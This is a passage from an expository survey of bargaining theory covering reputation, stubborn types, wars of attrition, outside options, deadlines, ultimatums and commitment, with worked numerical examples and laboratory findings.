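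The less patient side only has to keep demanding 60%. The patient side will refuse only if it expects its rival to lower that demand soon. Each time the rival doesn't, the patient side has to raise its estimate that the rival is stubborn, so there must be a latest date by which it gives in. Fanning and Wolitzky explain why that date comes almost at once. Just before it, the patient side can gain by waiting only if it thinks its rival is very likely to lower the demand in the short time left. If most of that time passes without a lower demand, it must think the same about the remainder, and so on. After a few such disappointments, it would be nearly sure that its rival was stubborn and could no longer expect a better offer, so waiting can't have been worthwhile in the first place.

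In this case, a 1% reputation is worth about as much as a provable commitment. This depends heavily on the patient side having no reputation of its own.

### Abreu and Gul's war of attrition

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, allowed for doubt about both sides. Their model has three steps:

1. One side announces a demand. A stubborn type announces its fixed demand, and a flexible bargainer chooses a stubborn type to imitate.
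2. The other side accepts or announces a demand of its own, chosen in the same way.
3. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each side decides how long to hold out before conceding. A side that concedes takes what the other's demand leaves. Stubborn types never concede.

The model doesn't let either side propose a compromise in the third step, but Myerson's result explains why this isn't a serious omission. A side that changes its demand reveals that it is flexible, while its rival might still be stubborn. This puts it in the position of Myerson's patient side, which can expect only what the rival's demand leaves. Offering a compromise is therefore practically the same as conceding. Abreu and Gul prove this for any timetable of offers, as long as both sides can make them frequently.

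What remains is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will quit first. Write a for the share a side demands and r for its discount rate. If side j concedes now, it gets 1 − aᵢ. Waiting costs it rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) a week. But if side i concedes in the meantime, side j gets aⱼ instead, a gain of aᵢ + aⱼ − 1. Side j is indifferent between conceding and waiting if side i concedes at a weekly rate λᵢ that makes the expected gain equal to the cost:

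λᵢ(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1) = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)

so that

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1)

Each side concedes at random, at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. If side i conceded more slowly, side j would give in at once. If side i conceded faster, side j would certainly wait, and side i would then do better to concede immediately than to prolong the contest.

The longer a side goes without conceding, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Its reputation grows at the same rate λᵢ until it reaches certainty. Abreu and Gul show that both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If the patient side's reputation did so first, a flexible rival would then give in immediately. Expecting this, the patient side would stop conceding shortly beforehand and so would not keep up the steady rate of concession that the contest requires.

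Usually one side's reputation for stubbornness would reach certainty sooner, so the slower side must concede immediately with some probability to make up the difference. If it does not concede, its reputation jumps. Only one side can do this, because if each thought the other might concede at the start, each would wait a moment to find out.

### Twenty-three weeks against 230

Suppose the patient side and the impatient side both demand 60% of the surplus, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Either side would get 40% by conceding, so the winner gains an extra 20% of the surplus.

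The impatient side loses 10% of 0.4, or 0.04, by waiting a week. To keep it willing to wait, the patient side has to concede at a rate of 0.04/0.2, or 20% a week. The patient side loses only 0.004 by waiting a week, so the impatient side concedes at just 2% a week.

The patient side's reputation for stubbornness grows faster because it concedes faster when it is flexible. A flexible patient side would have a good chance of giving in each week, so each week without a concession is strong evidence that it is stubborn. Its reputation rises from 1% to about 7% after ten weeks, 55% after 20 and 100% after 23. At 2% a week, the impatient side's reputation would still be only 1.6% after 23 weeks and would take 230 weeks to reach 100%.

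The impatient side therefore has to concede at the start. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the probability. Writing p for a side's initial reputation, the slower side i concedes immediately with probability

1 − pᵢ × pⱼ^(−λᵢ/λⱼ)

In this example, that probability is 1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−0.1), or about 98%. In the other 2% of cases, the impatient side's reputation jumps from 1% to 63%, and the two sides then hold out on equal terms for up to 23 weeks.

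A flexible patient side can expect about 0.597 of the surplus, nearly its full demand. A flexible impatient side can expect 0.4, which is what it gets by conceding at once. This is well above the 1/11 it would get in Rubinstein's game, but only because the patient side asked for no more than 60%. If the patient side had demanded 90%, the impatient side would still have conceded at once with a probability of about 94%.

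To start on level terms when both sides demand 60%, the impatient side would need a reputation of 0.01^0.1, or 63%. A smaller improvement would hardly help it. With a reputation of 10%, it would give in at once 84% of the time, and with 50%, only 21%. Either improvement would leave the patient side worse off, but the impatient side would still expect only 0.4, because holding out longer would cancel any gain. Above 63%, the positions reverse quickly. If the impatient side had a reputation of 80%, the patient side would give in at once about nine times in ten.

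By the same formula, Myerson's result is fragile. If the impatient side has a 1% reputation for stubbornness, the patient side needs a reputation of only 0.01^10, or one in 10^20, to be equally strong. Myerson's one-sided result therefore holds only if it is practically certain that the patient side is flexible. A bargainer who could prove a commitment would avoid this problem, because its reputation would be 100%.

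Two equally patient sides with the same demands and reputations would not settle so quickly. Neither would concede at the start, and if both demanded 60% of the surplus, each flexible side could expect only 40%, with the remaining fifth lost to delay. They would never reach agreement only if both were really stubborn, which happens once in 10,000 negotiations.

### Why the shares return to Rubinstein's

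So far each side has had only one demand to imitate. When there are several, a demand becomes less convincing evidence of stubbornness as more flexible bargainers make it. Suppose 1% of patient bargainers are stubborn, half of them demanding 60% and half 90%. If every flexible patient bargainer asked for 90%, someone making that demand would have only a 0.5% chance of being stubborn, while anyone asking for 60% would certainly be stubborn. Flexible bargainers therefore randomize among demands so that each one they use is equally profitable. A larger demand brings more if it succeeds, but it also makes the rival harder to beat.

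This follows from the formula for λ. When both reputations are equal, the contest favours the side that loses less each week by refusing the other's offer. If the patient side demands 10/11, it leaves the impatient side 1/11, and refusing this loses the impatient side 1/110 of the surplus a week. The patient side would lose as much by refusing only if it were offered 10/11, which would meet its demand. If the impatient side demands more than 1/11, the patient side loses less by refusing and wins the contest.

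If the patient side gets greedier and demands 95%, the impatient side loses only 0.5% of the surplus a week by refusing the remaining 5%. The impatient side can then demand almost half and have the advantage, because the patient side would lose slightly more than 0.5% a week by refusing the rest.

The side with the advantage doesn't always win outright. Suppose the patient side demands 90% and the impatient side 20%, so that the impatient side's reputation grows four-fifths as fast as its rival's. The impatient side gives in at once about 60% of the time if both start with reputations of 1%, and 94% of the time if both start with reputations of one in a million. Lower starting reputations take longer to reach certainty, so the difference between the two growth rates has more time to compound.

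Abreu and Gul study what happens as the chance of meeting a stubborn type shrinks towards zero at a similar pace on both sides. They prove that if the stubborn types cover a fine enough range of demands, delay disappears and the shares approach those in Rubinstein's game, so the patient side again gets 10/11. This result doesn't depend on which stubborn demands are common and which are rare.

This version of the result is sturdier than Rubinstein's in one way. In his game, a side gains if it can make counteroffers sooner after a refusal. An impatient side that could counter ten times as quickly as its rival would get half of the surplus. In Abreu and Gul's model, replying faster makes no difference once both sides can reply quickly, and only patience and reputation matter.

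The return to 10/11 depends on the rival believing that someone might stubbornly insist on that much. If the largest believable demand is 60%, a flexible impatient side can always get 40% by conceding. A patient bargainer may therefore gain less from its patience where custom makes very unequal demands look like bluffs.

Stubborn types could also follow more elaborate plans, such as raising their demands over time or rewarding a rival who softens. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, allow for these plans and for actions that affect both sides during the talks, such as the policies two countries follow before signing a trade treaty. They find that when both sides are equally patient and there is very little doubt, a bargainer can do no better than imitate the simplest type, which never changes its demand or its behaviour.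 But they assume that stubborn types announce their plans truthfully. Fanning and Wolitzky note that the result can fail if many bargainers who sound stubborn are of a type that eventually gives way, because the rival then has a reason to wait.

### Demands that might become binding

Abreu and Gul's stubborn types are stubborn before the talks begin. In Shinsuke Kambe's 1999 model, both sides start out flexible and choose their demands freely, and each then has some chance of becoming bound by its demand. A minister might face this if she makes a public pledge without knowing whether her party will let her abandon it. Neither side can see whether the other has become bound.

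Each side wants the largest demand that won't put it behind in the contest that would follow. If neither randomizes, they make demands that add up to exactly the surplus and agree at once. Call the patient side 1 and the impatient side 2, and write p for a side's chance of becoming bound. The shares then satisfy

a₂/a₁ = (1%/10%) × (log p₁/log p₂)

The table shows the impatient side's share.

| Impatient side's chance of becoming bound | Share if the patient side's chance is 1% | Share if the patient side's chance is 0.01% |
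|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 17% | 29% |
| 50% | 40% | 57% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

If the two chances are equal, the impatient side gets 1/11 however large those chances are. Because the formula uses logarithms, making a weak commitment ten times as likely to hold doesn't help much. Between equally patient sides, chances of 1% and 0.1% would produce a 60–40 split. In Tatur's model of red lines, which leaves no time for delay, the same chances gave one side 10/11.

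All of these results assume that the two sides correctly predict each other's strategies. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks what a bargainer can secure without that assumption. The rival is rational and believes that the bargainer has become bound with at least probability p, but may hold any other beliefs about what the bargainer will do. If both sides are equally patient, a bargainer can guarantee itself

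1/(1 − ln p)

This is about 30% of the surplus if p is one in ten, 13% if it is one in 1,000, and 7% if it is one in a million.

To secure this much, the bargainer has to announce a demand that starts at the guaranteed share and adds compensation for every week of delay, until it demands everything. Because the opening demand is modest, the rival loses a lot by refusing and will keep refusing only if it expects a concession soon. When none comes, the rival quickly becomes convinced that the bargainer is bound. If the demand never grew, the rival could accept late and leave the bargainer with less than the guaranteed amount.

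Patience helps here too. In the running example with p at 1%, the same reasoning shows that the patient side can guarantee itself about 47% of the surplus and the impatient side about 5%. These guarantees don't determine what happens to the remaining 48% or so. But a small reputation still guarantees the impatient side less than it would get if everyone knew it was flexible and both sides played Rubinstein's game correctly.

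### When stubborn bargainers choose their demands

People who can't back down later may still choose their demands carefully. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, gives the example of Theresa May, who publicly set out red lines for Brexit, including leaving the single market, and would have faced severe penalties at home for abandoning them. A leader usually knows the size of such penalties better than foreign negotiators do.

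In Sanktjohanser's model, two equally patient sides make their demands at the same time. Stubborn bargainers choose what to demand but can never concede. This small change removes the clear prediction. When stubbornness is rare, the two sides may agree at once to split the surplus equally, or they may lose almost any share of it through delay.

In one equilibrium where each side has a 10% chance of being stubborn, everyone demands either a third or four-fifths of the surplus. Two bargainers who ask for a third agree immediately, while two who ask for four-fifths start a war of attrition. A flexible bargainer can expect only about 37% of the surplus. Both would do better if they each demanded half, but neither can gain by doing so alone, because the other would take an unexpected demand as a sign of flexibility and refuse it.

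The division can vary as well as the delay. One side might always demand three-quarters and the other a quarter, only because each expects it. Patience then no longer determines the shares, even when there is hardly any doubt that both sides are flexible. In Abreu and Gul's model, stubborn types stick to their demands whatever anyone believes, so a flexible bargainer can always gain a reputation for stubbornness by making the same demand as one of them. In Sanktjohanser's model, a bargainer who makes a demand that nobody expects may gain no such reputation.

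However, if some stubborn types are fixed on an even split, then as stubbornness becomes rare, the outcomes in which both kinds of bargainer make the same demands return to half each. People seem to get attached to particular shares, especially equal ones, so some version of the original prediction may still hold, though it is less secure for negotiators who choose their own red lines.

Sanktjohanser also finds equilibria in which stubborn bargainers reveal themselves by asking for less. Two stubborn bargainers whose demands conflict get nothing, so stubborn bargainers have more reason to be cautious. In these equilibria only flexible bargainers end up in long contests, so a delay is a sign that both sides could give way.

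### When the rival cannot be sure who is impatient

In the running example, the patient side knows that its rival discounts at 10% a week. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) studies the case where the patient side doesn't know its rival's rate, which might be either 10% or 1%. If both sides can imitate the usual stubborn types, and such types are very rare, the patient side does no better than it would against a rival it knew to be patient. An impatient rival therefore gets about half, even if the patient side thought it was probably impatient.

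When stubborn types are very rare, a contest must last a long time. An impatient rival would drop out fairly early, so the patient side would spend most of the contest facing someone as patient as itself. This benefits the rival whether it is patient or impatient. An impatient bargainer may therefore gain far more from hiding its impatience than from a slightly better reputation for stubbornness.

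This advantage is weaker if a bargainer can delay its first demand without looking flexible. A patient rival can then show its patience by waiting, because an impatient one would lose too much from the delay to copy it fully. Abreu and colleagues find that the uninformed side often does considerably better as a result, and that the talks can take much longer. The outcome then depends on the initial probability that the rival is patient.

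### Do people imitate stubborn bargainers?

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two bargainers announced demands at the same time. If the demands conflicted, they stayed fixed, and either bargainer could concede at any moment. In some sessions, subjects didn't know whether they were facing another person or a computer that made a fixed demand and never gave way. In a control treatment, they always faced another person.

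The computer played the stubborn types that the theory requires. Subjects made the computer's demand more often when their opponents might mistake them for the computer than in the control treatment. They seem to have understood that a demand is more convincing if a real stubborn type might have made it.

Embrey and colleagues also found people who opened by asking for exactly what the computer's demand would leave them. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had predicted such complementary types with an evolutionary model. In the model, flexible bargainers' more sophisticated behaviour slightly lowers their payoff, so stubborn ones never die out, and wherever some people insist on 60%, others come to ask for 40%. The two types agree at once when they meet, while a newcomer who asked for more than 60% would clash with both.

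The subjects departed from the theory in two main ways. They made aggressive demands more often than predicted, and their conflicts lasted longer. Many, however, asked for an even split. Longer conflicts would especially hurt an impatient bargainer, who in theory should nearly always give in at the start. The experiment supports the idea that people imitate stubborn types, but it gives less reason to expect the weaker side to recognise its position and concede as promptly as the model requires.

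## Burned bridges, deadlines and ultimatums

A reputation for stubbornness may take weeks to build, and the rival may never fully believe it. A bargainer can try to convince the rival at once by destroying its own way out. This is called burning a bridge, after the general who burns the bridge behind his troops so that they can't retreat. The phrase covers two acts with opposite effects on bargaining power. A bargainer that destroys its means of conceding has made a commitment and can win a larger share, but one that destroys its outside option, which is whatever it would get by leaving the negotiation for good, usually wins a smaller share.

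### What a lost outside option costs

Suppose two sides bargain over a surplus, and each gets the value of its outside option plus half of what remains. If one side's option is worth 20% of the surplus and the other side has none, 80% remains, so the first side gets 20% plus 40%, or 60%. If it destroys its option, its share falls to 50% and its rival's rises from 40% to 50%.

Equal division of the gain applies when talks could collapse at any moment and leave each side with its alternative. If the two sides can talk for as long as they like, an outside option matters only when it is better than what a side would get by bargaining. In the running example, the impatient side gets 1/11 in Rubinstein's game. An option worth 0.05 doesn't help, because the patient side knows that the impatient side would rather take 1/11 than leave. With an option worth 0.2, the impatient side gets 0.2, and destroying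 the option would cut its share by more than half.

An outside option also makes a commitment easier to believe. Schelling's house buyer needs a forfeit of more than $4,000 to rule out paying more than $16,000. If he could buy another house that would leave him $1,000 better off, a forfeit of just over $3,000 would be enough because he would lose less by walking away. A bargainer who plans to commit to a demand therefore has good reason to keep their alternatives.

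Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, found an exception where the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. A buyer who values it less can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, slow responses become less useful as a signal. Buyers who value the good highly then can't all accept immediately, and the seller ends up worse off than without the option. This depends on the buyer's private information, so it gives no general reason to destroy alternatives.

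### Troops, drivers and suppliers

The two acts differ in what the rival would get if the bargainer used the escape route. The route is a way of conceding if the rival would get what it wants, and an outside option if the rival would be left without an agreement.

An army holding a disputed riverbank with a bridge behind it can concede the ground by retreating. Burning the bridge removes that option, so an enemy that would rather go home than fight to the end no longer has a reason to attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the troops may lose their lives as well as the ground. Burning the bridge would weaken the same troops if they were mercenaries seeking higher wages from the prince who hired them, because their outside option in that negotiation is to cross the bridge home and leave him undefended.

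When two drivers each want to go first, one who can no longer brake has given up only the ability to let the other through. A crash would be no worse for him than before. If he threw away his seat belt instead, he could still brake and would have more reason to, so another driver who saw this would expect him to give way.

A firm that cancels its backup supplier can still agree to any price its main supplier asks, but it would now lose more by refusing. Cancelling may make sense for other reasons. For instance, it may persuade the main supplier to invest in special equipment, but the firm then gains from a larger surplus, not from a stronger bargaining position. To commit itself to a low price, the firm could promise to pay its other suppliers whatever it pays the main supplier, which would make every price concession expensive.

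A bargainer who burns a bridge to rule out a concession risks impasse, even with allies. In *Brook no compromise*, Yao (2025) studies factions in political parties and rebel alliances that use hardball tactics to block outcomes they dislike. These tactics can leave the factions unable to coordinate at all.

### When a good outside option defeats stubbornness

The rival's outside option limits what a committed bargainer can demand. A binding demand for half is useless against a rival who can get 0.6 elsewhere. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that an outside option can do more against a bargainer who is only imitating a stubborn type. In their model, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarise, each side might be a stubborn type with one known demand, and either side can leave at any time.

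Suppose a stubborn impatient side would demand 0.6, while the patient side could get 0.45 elsewhere. A stubborn patient side would demand 0.95, while the impatient side could get 0.07 elsewhere. Each side would rather leave than give in to a stubborn rival. A flexible side therefore gains nothing by making a stubborn side's demand, because the more convincing it is, the more likely its rival is to leave. Two flexible bargainers instead agree at once on Rubinstein's shares, 10/11 for the patient side and 1/11 for the impatient side. They never use their outside options, but having them restores the full value of patience.

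This defence works only against demands that leave the rival less than it could get elsewhere. If some stubborn types ask for 0.5, the impatient side can imitate them, since the patient side would rather accept 0.5 than take 0.45 elsewhere. Fanning and Wolitzky therefore think that Compte and Jehiel's result matters most when there are only a few stubborn types and they make aggressive demands.

Outside options don't always speed up agreement either. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci modelled firms and workers who can return to the market to find another partner. When searching costs almost nothing and equal numbers of firms and workers arrive, neither side gives in at the start, however rare stubborn types are. If workers often gave in at once, for example, firms would expect so much from the next worker that they would never concede to the current one. When both sides demand 60%, they lose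 a fifth of the surplus. Fanning and Wolitzky note that the loss might be smaller if stubborn types made a wider range of demands.

### Outside options in the laboratory

*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction on 272 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, each student had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer that demanded 70% and never accepted less. In some sessions, either side could also end the talks, and each then received a third of what remained. A third is more than the 30% the computer offered, so in theory nobody should have given in to its demand or gained by imitating it.

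When computers were present, 45% of the students' opening demands were for exactly 70% if nobody could leave, compared with 13% if they could. With the option to leave, the average delay between two students fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. In sessions without computers, the option made no clear difference to opening demands, and about one in ten students asked for more than two-thirds either way. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that these students had nothing definite to imitate because they had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would ask for.

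Faster agreement didn't leave the students better off overall, because they used the outside option too often. In sessions with both computers and outside options, pairs of students lost an average of 11% of the sum, and more than four-fifths of this loss came from students leaving. Students nearly always left when offered less than a third, as the theory predicts, but a substantial number also left when offered more. In sessions without computers, the average demand that made a student leave at once was 61%, so a typical student turned down 39% to take 33%. Heggedal and colleagues think students left partly because leaving gave both sides equal amounts and punished the greedy one. A bargainer who commits to 60% against a person with a decent alternative is therefore taking a greater risk than the theory suggests.

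### How a deadline changes the value of patience

So far the talks could go on indefinitely unless someone left. Suppose instead that they end on Friday, and neither side gets anything without an agreement. Whoever makes the last offer can then ask for almost everything, because the other side must accept it or get nothing. Being able to wait for years no longer helps the patient side, because no deal can be made after Friday.

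Both sides can anticipate this earlier in the week. The order of offers now matters far more than the discount rates. If the two sides exchange one offer a day from Monday, the patient side gets more than 99% of the surplus when it makes the Friday offer, but only about 3% when the impatient side makes it.

A deadline has less effect the further away it is. Suppose the two sides exchange one offer a week, the patient side opens and the impatient side makes the last offer. The patient side gets 10% if it opens one week before the end, 49% if it opens 13 weeks before and 86% if it opens 51 weeks before. Marginal Revolution's *A Rubinstein bargaining model with a finite time horizon* (2011) quotes the economist Randolph Sloof on a similar model in which both sides also have outside options. In that model, the threat to delay weakens over time. It typically determines the early offers, while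 the threat to leave determines the later ones.

Deadlines also make short commitments more useful, because the patient rival may not have time to wait for them to lapse. If the talks end on Friday, a commitment that is certain to hold until then is as good as a permanent one, even if the rival makes the last offer.

The deadline has to be real, however. If Friday's deadline arrives without a deal, both sides would rather meet again on Monday than lose the surplus, so they will probably extend any deadline they set themselves. A deadline is more convincing if neither side controls it, as when a law expires or the goods spoil.

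A bargainer with a deadline of its own may prefer to hide it. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2004), in *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline*, suggest that a principal might not tell a delegate about a private deadline until the last moment, because knowing it would weaken the delegate's position. They cite Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan, who suggested that a user whose software agent bargains for them does better by giving the agent a discount rate than a deadline.

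### Why commitment and a deadline can cause delay

In 1993, Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann modeled bargainers who, after refusing an offer, can never accept a worse one. They showed that this commitment can make bargainers wait for the deadline.

Suppose a fair lottery next week will decide who makes the last offer. If neither side has refused anything, each expects half. If the impatient side offers 0.6 this week and the patient side refuses, the patient side can take everything if it wins the lottery, and its rival will have to offer it 0.6 again if it loses. The patient side can therefore expect 0.8, so it has good reason to refuse. To get an agreement this week, the impatient side would have to offer about 0.98, and the patient side would have to offer about 0.83. Both do better by making no serious offer and waiting for the lottery, although each loses something by waiting.

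Calabuig and colleagues replaced the fixed deadline with one that may arrive after any refusal. As in their 2002 model, only the seller becomes committed, and it can partly back down at a penalty. If the penalty equals the amount conceded and the seller can give up at least half of the share it has refused, the two sides can agree at once, and the commitment still gives the seller an advantage. If it can give up less than half, a sufficiently patient buyer makes no serious offers. The two sides then agree only when it is the seller's turn to propose or the deadline arrives.

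Patience makes this kind of delay more likely, because patient bargainers lose little by waiting. If there is a 10% chance of a deadline after each refusal and the seller can't retreat at all, the buyer holds back whenever a round of delay reduces the value of a deal to each side by less than about 3%. With weekly offers, this condition holds if both sides discount at 1% a week, but not if both discount at 10%.

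A deadline can also weaken the link between patience and reputation. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) adds an uncertain deadline to the model in which flexible bargainers imitate stubborn ones. Deals tend to come at the start or shortly before the latest possible deadline. If stubborn bargainers are very rare and never change their demands, each side gets its share under the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient it is. In the running example, the impatient side would get half instead of 1/11.

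When stubbornness is rare, a contest lasts so long that its final stage decides it. By then, the risk that the talks will end matters much more than ordinary impatience. If the talks have about a week left on average, this risk adds 100 percentage points to each side's weekly discount rate. Rates of 1% and 10% become 101% and 110%, and Rubinstein's formula gives the patient side only 52%. Patience can matter again if stubborn types change their demands over time. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, the shares then match those in an alternating-offers game with the same uncertain deadline.

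### Who gains from the power to issue ultimatums

Some bargainers can end the talks by going to court, calling in an arbitrator or starting a war. An ultimatum is a demand backed by a threat to do so. Ekmekci and Hanzhe Zhang found that having this power can be a handicap, even though nobody has to use it. They first presented their model in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), and the published version is *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (2024).

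In the basic model, only one side can issue ultimatums. If its claim is justified, it never concedes, and it issues an ultimatum as soon as it has the chance. These chances arrive at random at a certain rate, perhaps when a lawyer becomes available or new evidence turns up. If its claim is unjustified, it can concede, wait or bluff with an ultimatum at any time. After an ultimatum, the rival either gives in or lets the court decide, and the court always favours a justified side over an unjustified one.

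As in Abreu and Gul's model, a side that holds out looks increasingly likely to be justified. But each week without an ultimatum also makes it look weaker, because a justified side might well have issued one by now. A low reputation therefore grows at the usual rate minus the arrival rate.

If both sides demand 60%, the patient side's reputation normally grows at 20% a week and the impatient side's at 2%. If the patient side can issue ultimatums, and chances to issue them arrive at a rate of 19% a week, its reputation grows at only 1% a week, so it loses a contest it would otherwise have won.

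When justified claims are very rare on both sides and there are many possible demands, Ekmekci and Zhang obtain a simple formula. The side that can issue ultimatums gets

(rival's discount rate) / (the higher of its own discount rate and the arrival rate + rival's discount rate)

The arrival rate therefore replaces the discount rate of the side that can issue ultimatums, but only if the arrival rate is higher. The rival's discount rate does not change. The table shows how this affects the impatient side.

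| Arrival rate per week | Impatient side's share if only the patient side can issue ultimatums | Impatient side's share if only the impatient side can |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 83% | 2% |

Under these conditions, the impatient side never benefits from its own access to a court, but it can benefit greatly from its rival's. If the patient side gets chances at a rate of 10% a week, it is treated as if it were as impatient as its rival.

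The impatient side exploits this by demanding nearly everything. Suppose the arrival rate is 10% a week and the patient side asks for 60%. If the impatient side asks for 95%, the wide gap between the demands slows the usual growth of the patient side's reputation to about 7% a week, which is less than the arrival rate, so its reputation falls. The patient side can prevent the decline by asking for no more than half.

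Ekmekci and Zhang find that when justified claims are more common, the power to issue ultimatums can help an unjustified bargainer with a middling reputation. This can happen if unjustified bargainers bluff so often that they issue more ultimatums than justified ones do, because a week without an ultimatum then makes a bargainer seem more likely to be justified. The power never helps such a bargainer if ultimatums are expensive enough to issue or cheap enough to resist.

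Several American states, including California and Texas, bar lawyers from threatening criminal or disciplinary action to strengthen their position in settlement talks. One of the main reasons is that such threats seem to give an unfair advantage. Ekmekci and Zhang show that the advantage isn't guaranteed, but they assume that the other side draws the right conclusion from a lawyer's earlier silence, which a frightened defendant may not do.

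The side that faces ultimatums can also commit itself. Some baseball and hockey teams pledge to go to arbitration whenever a player files for it. This deters players with weak cases from bluffing, but it also obliges the team to fight strong cases. Ekmekci and Zhang find that such a pledge can help a side with a low reputation and harm one with a high reputation. When justified claims are very rare, it doesn't change either side's share.

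Ekmekci and Zhang's 2023 draft, *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, also covers disputes in which both sides can issue ultimatums. If both get the chance often enough, wasteful delays remain even when justified claims are very rare. Easier access to courts or arbitrators can therefore make disputes harder to settle.

### Threatening to leave

Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, reaches a more encouraging conclusion about a related tactic, the take-it-or-leave-it offer, which combines a threat to make no more concessions with a threat to leave unless the rival accepts. Some obstinate bargainers have to carry out both threats, and flexible ones can imitate them. Ozyurt finds that if one side can create a deadline this way, bargaining has a single, efficient outcome, and power shifts towards the side that can influence the deadline.

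The two models may differ because waiting reveals different things in each. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, a justified side issues an ultimatum at the first chance, so each week without one makes a side's claim to be justified less credible. A bargainer that announces on Monday that it will leave on Friday loses no credibility by staying until Thursday. For the impatient side, a threat with a date may therefore work better than a standing threat to sue. The date also limits how long the patient side can profitably wait. But if the impatient side is still bargaining the following Monday, the patient side knows the threat was a bluff and can go back to waiting.

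## When both sides commit to incompatible demands

Most of the tactics described so far work best when the rival sees a commitment before making its own. Schelling shows what can happen otherwise by returning to the culture in which "cross my heart" makes any offer final, and supposing that the house buyer and seller must bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is in the post, there is no sale, even though any price in between would have suited both.

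Each side must weigh this risk before signing. Suppose the impatient side could sign a demand for half of the surplus and the patient side could sign one for 10/11. If neither signs, they bargain freely and get 1/11 and 10/11. If the impatient side signs, it gets half if its rival hasn't signed and nothing if its rival has. Signing is worthwhile unless the impatient side thinks its rival is more than 82% likely to have signed.

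The patient side gains nothing by signing. It would get 10/11 of the surplus anyway from a rival who hasn't signed, and against one who has, signing would leave it with nothing instead of half. Demanding 10/11 could help only by deterring the impatient side, which a letter that arrives too late can't do.

Schelling adds that a bargainer who cannot be reached may gain by pretending not to know it. The other side will then worry that he has committed himself without realising the danger, and may hold back from committing itself.

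### Crawford's gamble on the cost of backing down

Bargainers can also clash when each sees the other's demand, if neither knew in advance how hard it would be to back down. A union leader might announce a figure before she knows how angry the members would be if she accepted less. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built the first formal model of commitment around this uncertainty.

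Crawford began with concession costs that could take any value within a range, but this version proved too hard to solve. He then concentrated on two possibilities, in which backing down is either easy or too expensive to consider. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives a simplified version with three steps:

1. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the surplus, each side gets what it asked for and half of anything left over.
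2. If they don't fit, each side learns whether its own concession cost is zero or more than the whole surplus. It doesn't learn its rival's.
3. Each side sticks or concedes. If both stick, they reach an impasse. If both concede, each takes what the other's demand leaves, and they divide the rest equally.

Suppose each side has a 20% chance of a prohibitive cost. If both asked for half, they would agree at once. But consider what happens if one side asks for 60% instead:

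- There is a 16% chance that only this side is bound, in which case the rival concedes and it gets 60%.
- There is a 64% chance that neither side is bound. Both concede, and it gets 55%.
- There is a 16% chance that only the rival is bound, and it falls back to 50%.
- There is a 4% chance that both are bound, and it gets nothing.

The greedier demand brings 52.8% on average, so it is worth the risk. The rival can make the same calculation, so in equilibrium both ask for 60%, they lose the surplus in one of every 25 negotiations, and each expects 48%. Neither asks for more, because a rival who was free to concede would then refuse. The same reasoning limited the demands in Tatur's model of red lines.

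Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse when a prohibitive cost of backing down is less likely than not. Unreliable commitments are tempting because both sides are seldom bound at once. If prohibitive costs are more likely than not, the two sides can agree immediately, but they may still end in impasse. With a 90% chance of being bound, for example, each might demand 95% of the surplus, and they would lose it all 81% of the time. Neither would gain by giving way at the start, because that would bring only the 5% that the rival's demand leaves, while holding out brings 9.5% on average.

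### When everyone learns the costs

In many political disputes, both sides soon learn how much backing down would hurt each of them. Dutta's example is the Indian activist Anna Hazare's 2011 campaign for a tougher anti-corruption law. When Hazare and the government made their conflicting demands, nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had an enormous following, whose trust he would lose by backing down. The government had less to lose and gave way.

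Making the costs public doesn't prevent impasse if they can only be zero or prohibitive. The two sides may still make incompatible demands, even if they know that both will face the same cost. The result changes when intermediate costs are possible and each side learns the costs with a small error.

Suppose one side has demanded 0.8 and the other 0.6, and both then find that backing down costs 0.3. If the greedier side concedes, it gets the 0.4 its rival's demand leaves and keeps 0.1 after the cost. The other side would get only 0.2 by conceding, which is less than the cost, so it sticks to its demand and the greedier side backs down. Both would stick if the cost were above 0.4. If it were below 0.2, either might concede in principle, but Dutta shows that the small uncertainty about costs again leads the greedier side to back down.

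A large demand therefore makes the rival firmer. When two demands conflict, each side would rather have made the smaller one, so they don't stay in conflict. Dutta proves that, in this version, two sides facing the same cost never reach an impasse. Sides with independent costs also avoid impasse if high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

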